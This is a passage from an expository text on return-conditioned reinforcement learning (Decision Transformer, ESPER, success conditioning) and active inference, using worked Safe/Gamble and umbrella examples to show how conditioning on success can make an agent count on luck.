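| Decision Transformer | 74.7 |
| Imitating only the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 |
| Small return-conditioned network | 71.7 |
| Imitating all episodes | 51.9 |

The benchmarks also involved little or no randomness, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out, so the scores show little about how these methods handle an option like Gamble.

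### How much the return adds

The small network in the table is from Emmons and colleagues. It has two hidden layers and no transformer, and it sees only the current state and a target. They conclude that performance depends on giving the network enough capacity, preventing it from memorising the data, and choosing the right thing to condition on. In a set of maze tasks, the small network scored an average of 25.6 when conditioned on the return and 53.5 when conditioned on the desired location, while the Decision Transformer scored 19.8. Few episodes earned a reward of 1, so the data had few examples of how to get one, but every episode gave an example of how to reach some location.

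If imitating the best tenth of the episodes works about as well, as the third row of the table suggests, the target return may only be selecting which episodes the network copies. Chen and colleagues had found similar scores across their D4RL tasks, where the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1 and imitation of the best tenth 56.7. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compared the Decision Transformer with filtered imitation, which copies only the best episodes, on tasks where the reward arrives only at the end. These tasks supposedly suit the Decision Transformer, but filtered imitation did better on seven of nine datasets and averaged 78.2 to the Decision Transformer's 75.4, with half as many parameters and about a third of the training time.

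Omori and colleagues seem to be right about simulated robots with plentiful data, but their case is weaker where good episodes are scarce. In Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments, imitating the best tenth of a small dataset scored 29 on Breakout, compared with 268 for the Decision Transformer. A network that conditions on the return can also learn from bad episodes, because it uses them as examples of behavior that leads to low returns.

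Researchers have continued to change what the network conditions on and how. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes variants that replace the raw return with a value estimate from Q-learning. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues take the return out of the sequence and feed it in separately, which shortens the sequence by a third and improves scores. They also note that a target that is too high or too low generally hurts performance. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (2025), Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues train a network to produce a whole policy network for each command.

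Choosing the target is still a nuisance. Emmons and colleagues had to tune it for each task, and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an unknown target return adds considerably to the burden of tuning.

### A model that draws its own target

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games with very different scoring, and had the model choose the target. They moved the return after the observation in the sequence, so that the model learns to predict it. For each situation $s$, which here includes the recent history, the model has a forecast $P(R \mid s)$ of the returns that the recorded players went on to get. Drawing a target from this forecast would only reproduce their average play. Lee and colleagues therefore introduce an event, "expert", whose probability rises exponentially with the return,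 and draw the target from

$$P(R \mid s, \text{expert}) \propto P(R \mid s)\, \exp\left( \kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} \right) .$$

$R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest possible returns, and $\kappa$, which they set to 10, controls how strongly the draw favours high returns. A return must be both high and plausible to have much chance of being drawn. The model then picks an action suited to the drawn return and draws a new target at the next step.

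"Expert" is the optimality variable under another name. Averaging over the targets that the model might draw, and applying Bayes's rule, gives

$$p(a \mid s, \text{expert}) \propto p(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}\left[ \exp(R/\alpha) \mid s, a \right], \qquad \alpha = \frac{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}{\kappa} .$$

This is control as inference at temperature $\alpha$, applied to the return for the rest of the episode, with the recorded players' habits, $p(a \mid s)$, as the prior over actions. It leaves out Levine's correction for luck. With returns from 0 to 3, as in the two-option example, $\kappa = 10$ gives a temperature of 0.3. If the recorded players chose Safe and Steady equally often, the model picks Safe 70% of the time, the same as under control as inference. If they chose Steady nine times in ten, it picks Safe 20% of the time, and $\kappa$ would have to exceed about 26 before Safe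 became the more likely choice. In either case, if a user entered a target of 1 by hand, the model would pick Safe every time.

Over the 41 games, the model averaged 126% of human performance, excluding the top and bottom quarters of scores, compared with 101% for the play in its training data. It beat plain imitation in 31 games, but models trained on a single game did better.

The robot system π\*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler condition. It starts with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The system uses these predictions to estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it was than the robot's usual behaviour in that situation. Training examples include the text "Advantage: positive" if the estimate is above a threshold and "Advantage: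 negative" otherwise. After training, the robot runs with the positive label. For making espresso and folding varied laundry, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

*ExToken* (2026) cites this method as background for its work on robot learning. The method uses supervised training, as upside-down reinforcement learning does, but it also predicts future reward, which Schmidhuber had set out to avoid.

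### What the network believes and what it wants

The weights of a return-conditioned policy encode an estimate of $p(\text{action} \mid \text{situation, return})$, and the target return is a separate input. Researchers can therefore easily test the target's effect by changing it while keeping the weights fixed.

Srivastava and colleagues tested a trained spacecraft-landing agent, averaging 100 episodes for each command, and found a correlation of about 0.98 between desired and obtained returns, even though most of the later training had used episodes close to the maximum score. Chen and colleagues found that desired and obtained returns matched almost perfectly in Pong and on two of the robots. In Seaquest, when they set a target above the best score in the data, the agent's return also exceeded that score.

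Emmons and colleagues got a worse result with a walking robot, using data that came half from a mediocre policy and half from an expert. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network had learned to imitate one policy or the other, and could not produce returns between theirs.

Where the input works, changing it makes the agent pursue something else, although the agent has learned nothing about the world. On the Humean theory, this is a change of desire without a change of belief, and Schmidhuber calls the input *desire*.

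The subtraction at run time suggests that the target is a goal rather than a forecast, even though the network learned from returns that really did follow. Suppose the target is 100 and the agent loses 10 points by crashing into something. The program subtracts −10, so the target for the rest of the episode rises to 110. A sensible forecast of future reward would not rise because of a crash. Srivastava and colleagues had to cap the target in the spacecraft task because penalties could push it beyond anything achievable. The target behaves like Anscombe's shopping list, where the shopper crosses off the eggs once they are in the basket but needs eggs again if he drops them.

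Chen and colleagues also built a version that predicts its own return instead of receiving a target. In the task with the key and the door, its predicted chance of success rose or fell with events such as whether the agent had picked up the key. The forecast and the target are on the same scale, and the same kind of network handles both, but missing the key lowers the forecast and leaves the target unchanged.

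Lee and colleagues' model mixes belief and preference. It draws each target from a forecast, so the target tends to fall when the game is going badly, as a belief about the score would. The preference for high returns is set by $\kappa$, which stays fixed whatever happens in the game.

It is less clear that the weights hold only beliefs. Training corrects them until they fit what happened, as with the detective's record, but what happened includes the recorded players' choices. Schmidhuber imagines a video game in which two equally long paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The network goes left half the time if past episodes used each path equally often, and 90% of the time if nine in ten went left, although the command gives no reason to prefer either side.

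Some of the goal can also end up in the weights. Because Srivastava and colleagues train on the best episodes, their agents may stop obeying commands for low returns. Filtered imitation puts the whole goal in the weights and takes no command. A robot trained this way may walk just like a Decision Transformer with a high target return, and an observer who saw only the two robots walking could not tell which had a separate input for its goal. Changing a single number can make the Decision Transformer walk badly, but to make the other robot do the same, someone would have to select different episodes and retrain it.

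## Why conditioning on success can make an agent count on luck

Most of the examples so far have compared Safe with Steady, where nothing depends on chance. Gamble reintroduces chance and shows a fault that control as inference and return-conditioned policies share. Because success is evidence that the agent chose well and also that it was lucky, conditioning on success raises the probability of both.

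The woman who supposes that she has arrived at work dry has the same problem. Suppose it rains on 20 mornings in 100, she takes her umbrella half the time whatever the weather, and she gets wet only when it rains and she has no umbrella. She then arrives dry on 90 mornings, 50 of them with the umbrella. Supposing that she is dry therefore raises the probability that she took it from 0.5 to 0.56. It also lowers the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.11, because it rains on only 10 of the 90 mornings when she arrives dry. She can choose to take the umbrella, but supposing that she is dry has no effect on the weather.

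### Exact inference on the two-option example

Once the designer has subtracted 3 from every reward, Safe gives −2, and Gamble gives 0 with probability 0.25 and −3 otherwise. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities of success are

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{Safe}) = e^{-2} \approx 0.135,$$
$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{Gamble}) = 0.25 \times e^{0} + 0.75 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.287 .$$

If the two options are equally probable beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

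$$P(\text{Gamble} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.287}{0.287 + 0.135} \approx 0.68 .$$

The agent takes the worse option about two times in three and earns 0.83 on average. A coin flip would earn 0.875.

The same calculation changes the odds of the gamble itself. Winning contributes 0.25 of the 0.287, so

$$P(\text{win} \mid \text{Gamble, success}) = \frac{0.25}{0.287} \approx 0.87 .$$

If the agent gambled and succeeded, it probably won the gamble. That inference is correct for past successes, but the agent still has only a one-in-four chance of winning its next gamble.

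In longer tasks the fault enters through one term of the soft Bellman equations. When an action can lead to several next states, exact inference gives

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp V(s')\right],$$

where the average is over the possible next states $s'$. One excellent outcome can dominate an average of exponentials even if it is improbable and the alternatives are terrible. Levine warns that an agent using this equation may take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

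### Holding the odds fixed

According to Levine, exact inference in effect assumes that the agent can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, subject to a penalty equal to the KL divergence of the altered dynamics from the true ones. With a 0.87 chance of winning, Gamble would give an average reward of 2.61. Subtracting the divergence of those odds from the true ones, about 0.86, leaves 1.75, well above Safe's reward of 1. An agent that really could improve its odds under that penalty would therefore be right to gamble.

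Levine's correction removes this imaginary power. It looks for the distribution over trajectories that comes closest to the one conditioned on success, but it considers only distributions in which the starting state and the dynamics keep their true probabilities. The equation becomes

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

an ordinary average. On the original scale, Gamble is now worth 0.75 and Safe 1, so the agent gambles with probability

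$$\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75} + e^{1}} \approx 0.44 .$$

The remaining 44% has nothing to do with luck. It comes from the entropy bonus, and the agent would choose Steady exactly as often. Lowering the temperature makes the difference between the two calculations plain:

| Temperature | Gamble, exact inference | Gamble, odds held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.08 |

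A designer who lowers the temperature to make the agent pursue reward more strictly gets the opposite result under exact inference.

Statisticians call the corrected procedure *variational inference*, which means choosing the closest distribution from a restricted family instead of computing the exact answer. They usually restrict the family to make a calculation manageable, but here the restriction is meant to change the answer. Levine admits that departing from plain probabilistic inference in this way is a little unsatisfying. Under the restriction, the goal can change the agent's probabilities for its own actions, but not its beliefs about anything it does not control. The woman may conclude that she took her umbrella, but she has to leave the chance of rain at 0.2.

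### Asking for a return of 3

A return-conditioned policy has the same problem in a starker form. Suppose its training data contain 1,000 episodes, 500 of Safe and 500 of Gamble. Safe always returned 1, while Gamble returned 3 in 125 episodes and 0 in the other 375. Every episode with a return of 3 was a gamble, so a user who enters 3 as the target return gets an agent that always gambles and averages 0.75. If the user enters 1 instead, the agent always plays Safe and earns a higher average of 1.

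Filtered imitation does no better, because the best tenth of these episodes are all winning gambles. Letting the model sample its own target return, as Lee and colleagues' Atari model does, doesn't help either. With their setting of $\kappa = 10$ and returns from 0 to 3, their formula gives Gamble a probability of 99.5%.

In this example the user can solve the problem by entering 1, but sometimes no target works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes such a case. In one version, the agent chooses between a good option that returns 1 nine times in ten and a bad option that returns 1 once in ten. Both otherwise return 0. The recorded agent chose the bad option 90% of the time, so in 100 episodes the good option brings 9 successes from 10 attempts and the bad option brings 9 from 90.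 A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks each option half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking the good option would average 0.9. The only other target in the data is 0, which does worse.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba give an exact test for whether a target is usable. They call a target *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it always reaches it. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained network, a target is consistently achievable if and only if knowing that an episode reached it doesn't change the predicted results of the agent's actions. A return of 3 fails this test because knowing that an episode reached it raises the predicted chance that Gamble wins from 0.25 to 1. A return of 1 passes because only Safe produces it, and Safe always gives a return of 1.

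If conditioning on a target return fails because some recorded episodes reached it by luck, more data won't fix the problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* gives a gambling example in which one option always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the recorded agent chose uniformly at random, a third of the episodes that paid 1 came from the bad option. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses the bad option a third of the time, and averages $\frac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) + \frac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx -0.17$.

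### Taking luck out of the target

The repair that Paster and colleagues propose, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of episodes in which the agent behaved similarly. It works in three stages:

1. A network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions. A second network tries to predict the next state from the cluster and the history so far, and the first network's training penalises clusters that help it do so. The clusters should therefore record what the agent did, but not how the environment happened to respond.
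2. Another network estimates the average return in each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the two-option example, an ideal version would put all the gambles in one cluster, with an average return of 0.75, and all the Safe episodes in another, with an average of 1. No episode would then be labeled 3. The highest target would be 1, and an agent conditioned on it would choose Safe.

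*You Can't Count on Luck* tests ESPER on the paper's gambling example, on Connect Four against an opponent that plays one column unpredictably, and on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The best possible average score in each is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

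The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer a much lower score on Connect Four, at most 0.2, so the direction of that gap is clear but its size is uncertain. In the game 2048, using all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy, but it brought ESPER's results closer to its targets. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable.

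In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) find two further weaknesses in ESPER. ESPER removes luck in how states change but ignores luck in the rewards, and when two quite different behaviours have the same average return, its policy blends them. They give the example of a choice between a certain 10 and a 1% chance of 100. A policy conditioned on the highest recorded return picks the gamble, which is worth only 1 on average. They argue that a good policy should maximise over its actions and average over everything else.

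One method conditions the policy on a learned code that summarises the rest of the episode, rather than on a return. Training requires the code to carry no information about the reward or next state beyond what the history and current action provide, but it may still carry information about the agent's later actions. Before acting, the program samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. If the data reflect the true environment and training is perfect, each estimate equals the average return the policy will get when given that code.

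On choices like the one in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, Yang and colleagues' method came close to the best possible score, while return conditioning and imitation of the successful episodes learned no preference between the options. Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent often slips sideways. When the recorded agent was fairly competent, all the methods did about equally well. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, but Yang and colleagues' method still performed reasonably well.

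This repair gives up much of what made return-conditioned policies distinctive, because the user no longer specifies the return they want. The program instead estimates how good each available pattern of behaviour is and chooses the best, much as an ordinary reinforcement learner does with single actions.

### Nearly deterministic environments

Without randomness there is no luck to mistake for skill, so one might expect return conditioning to work wherever results are almost certain. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limited version of this. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and each action has one usual result, from which it departs with probability at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that a proportion of at least $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes reached the target from every starting state, and that the program subtracts rewards from the target as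 they arrive. Then

$$\text{target} - \text{average return} \le \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2 .$$

Even when $\epsilon$ is small, the bound can be large if the target return is rare, because $1/\alpha$ is then large. In the example with the good and bad options, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and 18% of episodes returned 1, so the bound is about 0.76, while the actual shortfall is 0.5. If $\epsilon$ is zero and the data include the best achievable return from every starting state, a policy conditioned on that return is optimal.

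The requirement that the data include the target can be hard to meet even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task whose first action leads to one of two places. In the better place the right action earns 1 per step, but the recorded agent took it only 10% of the time. In the worse place the right action earns 0.5, and the recorded agent took it half the time. A total of 5 requires either five right actions in the better place, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000, or ten in the worse place, at about 1 in 1,000. A policy conditioned on 5 therefore nearly always starts by going to the worse place. In an episode of 20 steps, only a target above 10 would send it to the better one, and fewer than one episode in ten billion has a return that high.

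This mistake is the reverse of the one with Gamble. The agent controls its later actions, but the calculation treats them as chance events that will turn out as they did for the recorded agent. *Dynamic programming*, which computes values one step at a time, as Q-learning does, avoids the problem because it needs examples only of individual steps. It can also combine the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another, which return conditioning cannot do in general.

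Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks. They recorded a point moving at random on a plane and rewarded it for reaching the centre. Return-conditioned policies did well when the rewards rose gradually towards the centre. When the researchers surrounded the centre with a ring of penalties, almost no recorded episode had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never achieved one. Dynamic programming did better than return-conditioned policies on most of the D4RL robot datasets they tried, though the Decision Transformer did better on a small set of good human demonstrations.

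Their analysis covers training once on fixed data, whereas upside-down reinforcement learning keeps collecting new episodes and retraining. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies this repeated process for finite environments and unlimited data, where each command is to reach a goal in a given number of steps. In a deterministic environment, the policy is optimal from the first update onwards. In environments close enough to a deterministic one, it is nearly optimal after any finite number of updates. The paper also proves near-optimality in the limit of endless updates for two special cases, and in general for a version that mixes some random action into every update.

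The method can be unstable in environments that are further from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues construct random environments in which an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics produces a large change in how often the agent reaches its goal. Each has a transition with a probability of exactly zero, which a tiny change can make possible. Conditioning gives such rare events great influence, because a command for a return of 3 would still select Gamble if it produced that return only once in a million attempts. Štrupl and colleagues also point out that Schmidhuber's original paper had proposed using expected returns in random environments, as ESPER later did. Many users kept the simpler version because their environments were nearly deterministic.

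### Choosing what counts as success

A more favourable view of conditioning comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Russo considers tasks that end in either success or failure. *Success conditioning* is filtered imitation that keeps only the successful episodes of a starting policy $\pi_0$. Bayes's rule gives the new policy:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} .$$

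Russo proves that this policy exactly solves an optimisation problem. Among all policies within a certain distance of $\pi_0$, it has the greatest improvement in success rate, to a first approximation. The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a) \left( \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - 1 \right)^2 ,$$

which makes it expensive to favour actions that $\pi_0$ rarely took. The data set the limit on this distance. It depends on *action-influence*, which is the variance of the success rate across the actions that $\pi_0$ might take, divided by the square of the average success rate. If all actions succeed equally often, the policy does not move.

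Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the success rate. When it falls short, it has changed the policy too little. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the agent starts by choosing each equally often, conditioning on success raises the probability of choosing the better option only to 0.505, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy.

This seems to contradict everything that went wrong with Gamble. Russo's explanation is that those failures come from a success criterion that does not match the real objective. If the objective is the average return, a matching criterion scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with that probability. In the two-option example this is Cooper's scaling, with success probabilities of 1/3 for Safe and 1/4 for Gamble, so conditioning again gives Safe a probability of 4/7. Other criteria,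 starting from the same even split, give different results:

| What counts as success | Probability of Safe | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| Drawn with probability return/3 | 0.57 | 0.893 |
| A return of at least 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| A return of 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

A mismatched criterion can help, as the third row shows, because it exaggerates a difference that favours the better option. In Russo's formula, the improvement from a substitute criterion divided by the improvement from the matching one equals the square root of the ratio of their action-influences, multiplied by the correlation between the two criteria's rankings of the actions. For a return of 3, the square root is 7 and the correlation is −1, so the average reward falls by 0.125, seven times the 0.018 it gains under the matching criterion.

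Russo's diagnosis also fits exact control as inference, where the probability of success is $e^{r}$. By that measure, Gamble is better on average, at 0.287 against 0.135. The diagnosis fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example with the good and bad options less well. Returns there are already 0 or 1, so the criterion matches the objective, yet the result is still far from the best. But conditioning on success did raise the average return from the recorded agent's 0.18 to 0.5, which matches the other kind of failure Russo describes, a large improvement that still falls short of the best result.

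Repeating the process can close the gap. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild conditions, repeated success conditioning approaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took, which answers a question Russo left open. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its expected return and rescales. The odds of Safe against Gamble start at 1 to 1 and grow by a factor of 4/3 each round, so Safe's probability reaches 0.95 after ten rounds and 0.997 after twenty. Earlier work had shown that an equivalent algorithm eventually converges, and Brun and Sun add explicit bounds on how long it takes. In tasks with many steps, the guaranteed rate can be much slower than that of standard planning methods.

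Repeating the process has a different effect from making the criterion stricter. Suppose the designer squares the probability of success assigned to each return, so that high returns count for more. Safe now succeeds with probability 1/9, but Gamble still succeeds with probability 1/4, because a win counts as certain success whatever the power. If the designer instead requires success in two separate attempts, Safe succeeds with probability 1/9 and Gamble with probability 1/16, because Gamble has to win twice. Each repetition applies the true odds again, whereas a stricter criterion gives more weight to the same piece of luck.

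### What the goal may change

Russo's result shows that an agent's goal can distort its beliefs about chance without spoiling its choice of action. Under the matching criterion, a gamble succeeds only if it wins, so conditioning on success raises Gamble's chance of winning to 1. This is a worse distortion than the 0.87 of exact control as inference, but the agent still leans towards Safe, because Bayes's rule compares the two options by their overall rates of success, which average over luck at the true odds. The distorted belief does no harm as long as the agent uses the calculation only to choose an action. An agent that also used the belief to plan what to do next would plan badly, because it would count on winnings it might not get.

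Good decisions seem to require that the goal not distort the part of the model that describes chance, though designers can prevent this at different points. Levine does so within the inference, ESPER and Yang et al. do so through the choice of target, and success conditioning relies on the environment to supply new outcomes at their true probabilities. This protection is unnecessary only when the environment is deterministic.

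This shield separates what the agent controls from what it does not. That is not quite the Humean division between belief and desire, because the agent's expectations about its own actions fall on the side that the goal may change. Someone who thinks that goals are beliefs could therefore accept the shield and say that an agent has two groups of beliefs with different rules for revising them. But they would have to explain why evidence should change one group and the goal should change the other, which a Humean can already explain.

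The shield also shows that success differs from an ordinary observation. If the woman observes that she is at her desk and dry, and has forgotten what the morning was like, she should lower her probability of rain to 0.11. But when she only supposes that she is dry, in order to decide about the umbrella, she has to shield her belief about the weather from that supposition.

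## Active inference with optimistic predictions: acting to make a forecast true

In control as inference, an agent supposes that it has succeeded and works out what it probably did. In the earlier version of active inference, the agent actually predicts that it will succeed, then acts until the prediction comes true. A hungry rat, for example, expects not to be hungry. This prediction is *optimistic*, meaning that it describes a favourable outcome and is hard to revise, so the rat must act to remove the mismatch between the prediction and what it senses.

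### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed active inference from a theory of perception. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel argue that a living thing has to stay within a narrow range of conditions, as a fish has to stay in water, and so has to avoid observations that would be improbable for a creature of its kind. The *surprise* of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, which is large when the agent's model gives $o$ a low probability. To calculate it exactly, the agent would have to consider every possible cause of the observation. It can instead use *variational free energy*:

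$$F = D\big(q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o) .$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state of the world, such as whether it will rain, and $q(s)$ is the agent's current estimate of it. The agent cannot calculate the two terms separately, but it can calculate their sum from $q$ and its *generative model*, a joint probability distribution over states and observations. KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

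The woman sees dark clouds, which appear on 42 mornings in 100, so the surprise is $-\ln 0.42$, about 0.87. If she keeps her old estimate of 0.2 for rain, the divergence from the correct posterior adds 0.12, which makes the free energy 0.98. Revising her estimate to 0.43 removes the divergence and lowers the free energy to 0.87. Only a different observation could lower it further. A clear sky, for example, has a probability of 0.58 and a surprise of 0.54.

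An agent can therefore reduce free energy by revising its estimates (and, more slowly, its model) or by acting to change what it senses. Its actions can change only some of what it senses. For example, the woman can move her arm but can't clear the sky.

### Predictions in place of motor commands

In the conventional account of movement, the brain's motor cortex calculates commands that drive the muscles. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that it sends predictions instead. To reach for a cup, the brain predicts the signals that the muscles and joints would send if the arm were making the movement. The spinal cord compares this prediction with the signals that actually arrive, and any mismatch makes muscles contract until it disappears. The knee-jerk reflex uses the same kind of circuit. When a doctor's hammer suddenly stretches a muscle, the muscle contracts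 to undo the change. In a voluntary movement, the prediction changes first, and the reflex adjusts the muscle to match it.

A prediction describes the result of a movement, while a command specifies the muscle contractions, which under a prediction the spinal cord determines. Adams and colleagues cite experiments in which half a second of electrical stimulation at one point in a monkey's motor cortex moved the arm to a particular place, wherever it had started. They admit that this evidence is controversial, because such stimulation is unnatural and can override the cortex's normal activity. They also argue that the connections descending from motor cortex anatomically resemble those that, in their theory, carry predictions in the visual system.

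Even if Adams and colleagues are right, this is better evidence that the brain specifies movements by their results than that those specifications are beliefs. In an older theory, threshold control, the brain also sets a condition and leaves the reflexes to produce the movement, but the theory doesn't treat that setting as a prediction. Adams and colleagues themselves write that the descending signals specify the "desired consequences" of a movement, and that the motor system should fulfil its predictions, whereas sensory systems would correct theirs.

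### Why the senses have to be turned down

Suppose the brain predicts that the hand is at 10 cm while the senses report it at 0. How far the brain revises its estimate depends on *precision*, the inverse variance of a prediction or signal, which sets how much weight it gets. If the prediction has precision $\pi_p$ and the sensory signal has precision $\pi_s$, the best estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{\pi_p \times 10 + \pi_s \times 0}{\pi_p + \pi_s} .$$

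With precisions of 9 for the prediction and 1 for the senses, the estimate is 9 cm. Revising the estimate removes only a tenth of the mismatch, and the remaining gap of 9 cm drives the reflex. As the hand moves, the sensed position approaches the predicted one, and the estimate climbs back to 10 cm. With the precisions reversed, the estimate falls to 1 cm, the gap is only 1 cm, and the arm hardly moves. If it took a gap of 2 cm to overcome the arm's weight, the arm would not move at all with the reversed precisions, and with the original ones it would stop about 2 cm short of the target.

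The body usually senses its own position fairly well, so the reversed case looks like the normal one. The theory therefore requires the brain to lower the precision of the senses when a movement begins. It must do so selectively, because if the reflex weighted the gap by the same sensory precision, its initial pull would be $1 \times 9$ in one case and $9 \times 1$ in the other, and lowering the precision would achieve nothing. Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, notes that the error signal that travels up to the brain and revises the estimate must be weak, while the one that activates the muscle stays strong.

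People feel the force of their own actions less strongly than outside forces, an effect called *sensory attenuation*. Wiese describes experiments in which people felt a force on the hand and tried to reproduce it. They pressed too hard when they used their own finger but not when they used a joystick to control a robot. Patients with schizophrenia made smaller errors when they used their own finger.

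A rival theory explains this without reference to precision. In this theory, the brain sends a copy of each motor command to a system that predicts the resulting sensations, and predictable sensations feel weaker. But people also feel an experimenter's touch less strongly while moving, and the brain cannot predict that touch from a copy of the command.

The evidence from tickling is less clear. In a 1999 study, Blakemore and colleagues used a robot to delay or redirect people's attempts to tickle themselves, and the touch became more ticklish, as the rival theory predicts. In 2015, Van Doorn and colleagues altered the movements without people noticing and found no increase. Wiese suggests that noticing the alteration draws attention to the skin, which raises the precision of the sensation. But when Van Doorn and colleagues asked people to look out for alterations, self-tickling still felt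 no stronger than being tickled. They think the search drew attention away from the skin. If attention can explain either result, the experiments need an independent measure of where people directed it.

These studies are good evidence that people sense less while they move, but weaker evidence that they must sense less in order to move. Patients with schizophrenia show less attenuation and can still move. According to the theory, this is because their predictions are more precise. If the senses have a precision of 9, a prediction with a precision of 81 again gives an estimate of 9. Wiese reports that *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) simulated this, and that the agent wrongly inferred that an outside force was opposing it, much as a patient might have a delusion of being controlled. This explanation is ingenious, but it means that finding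 movement without attenuation would not refute the theory.

### The mountain car

Friston and colleagues tested the idea on a standard problem in reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up. It has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the momentum.

The researchers first chose a distribution over positions and speeds, concentrated on a stationary car at the target, then calculated extra forces that would carry a car there from anywhere on the landscape. They put the agent in this artificial world with its ability to act switched off. In each of 16 trials, a random push knocked the car away and the forces brought it back. The agent learned to expect this motion.

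For the test, the researchers removed the extra forces, switched action on and switched learning off. The agent still expected the car to travel to the target, and used the engine to get it there. The car backed away from the target, gathered speed, climbed the hill and then used a little force to stay there. An unexpected wind made almost no difference, because the agent treated the wind's effects as errors and cancelled them. When the researchers lowered the precision of the learned expectations, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary, then got stuck in a repeating cycle at the bottom, and finally the agent stopped trying to reach the target.

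Friston and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn such behaviour without any notion of reward, value or utility. The agent stores none of these, but the researchers still had to choose where the car should end up and solve the control problem for the training world. A later version in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gives the agent a cost function directly.

The experiment used the same numbers in two roles, like the word "butter" on the shopper's list and the detective's. During training, the expected motion was a belief, and learning corrected it until it matched what happened. During the test, it was false, and the agent changed the world to match it. The researchers switched the direction of fit by turning learning off and action on.

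The two-option example shows how much this depends on the training. When the agent chooses between Safe and Gamble, neither reward has arrived, so there is no sensory error to correct. The agent does what it expects to do, and researchers could train it to expect either choice. An optimistic prediction of a reward of 3 determines its choice only if it can also compare future errors. If it compared expected squared errors, it would get $(3-1)^2 = 4$ for Safe and $0.75 \times 3^2 = 6.75$ for Gamble, and would correctly choose Safe. But if Gamble paid off half the time, its expected error would fall only to 4.5, so the agent would still choose Safe even though Gamble's mean reward would now be higher, at 1.5.

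### Does action depend on a false belief?

An agent that moves by predicting that it is already moving seems to need a falsehood to get started. Wiese argues that it does, but locates the falsehood in the precision given to the senses:

1. A movement begins only if the prediction of moving outlasts the evidence that the body is still.
2. It outlasts that evidence because the brain gives the senses less precision than they really have.
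3. A precision estimate represents how reliable a signal is, so an estimate that is too low misrepresents the signal.
4. This error reliably makes action possible, and correcting it would impair action.

If active inference is true, action depends on systematic and useful misrepresentation. Wiese thinks active inference is probably true, because it explains sensory attenuation and why people can imagine a movement without making it.

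Wiese sets aside the prediction that the arm is moving, though it might seem more obviously false, because it may be more like a desire, and someone who wants hot tea but has none isn't misrepresenting anything.

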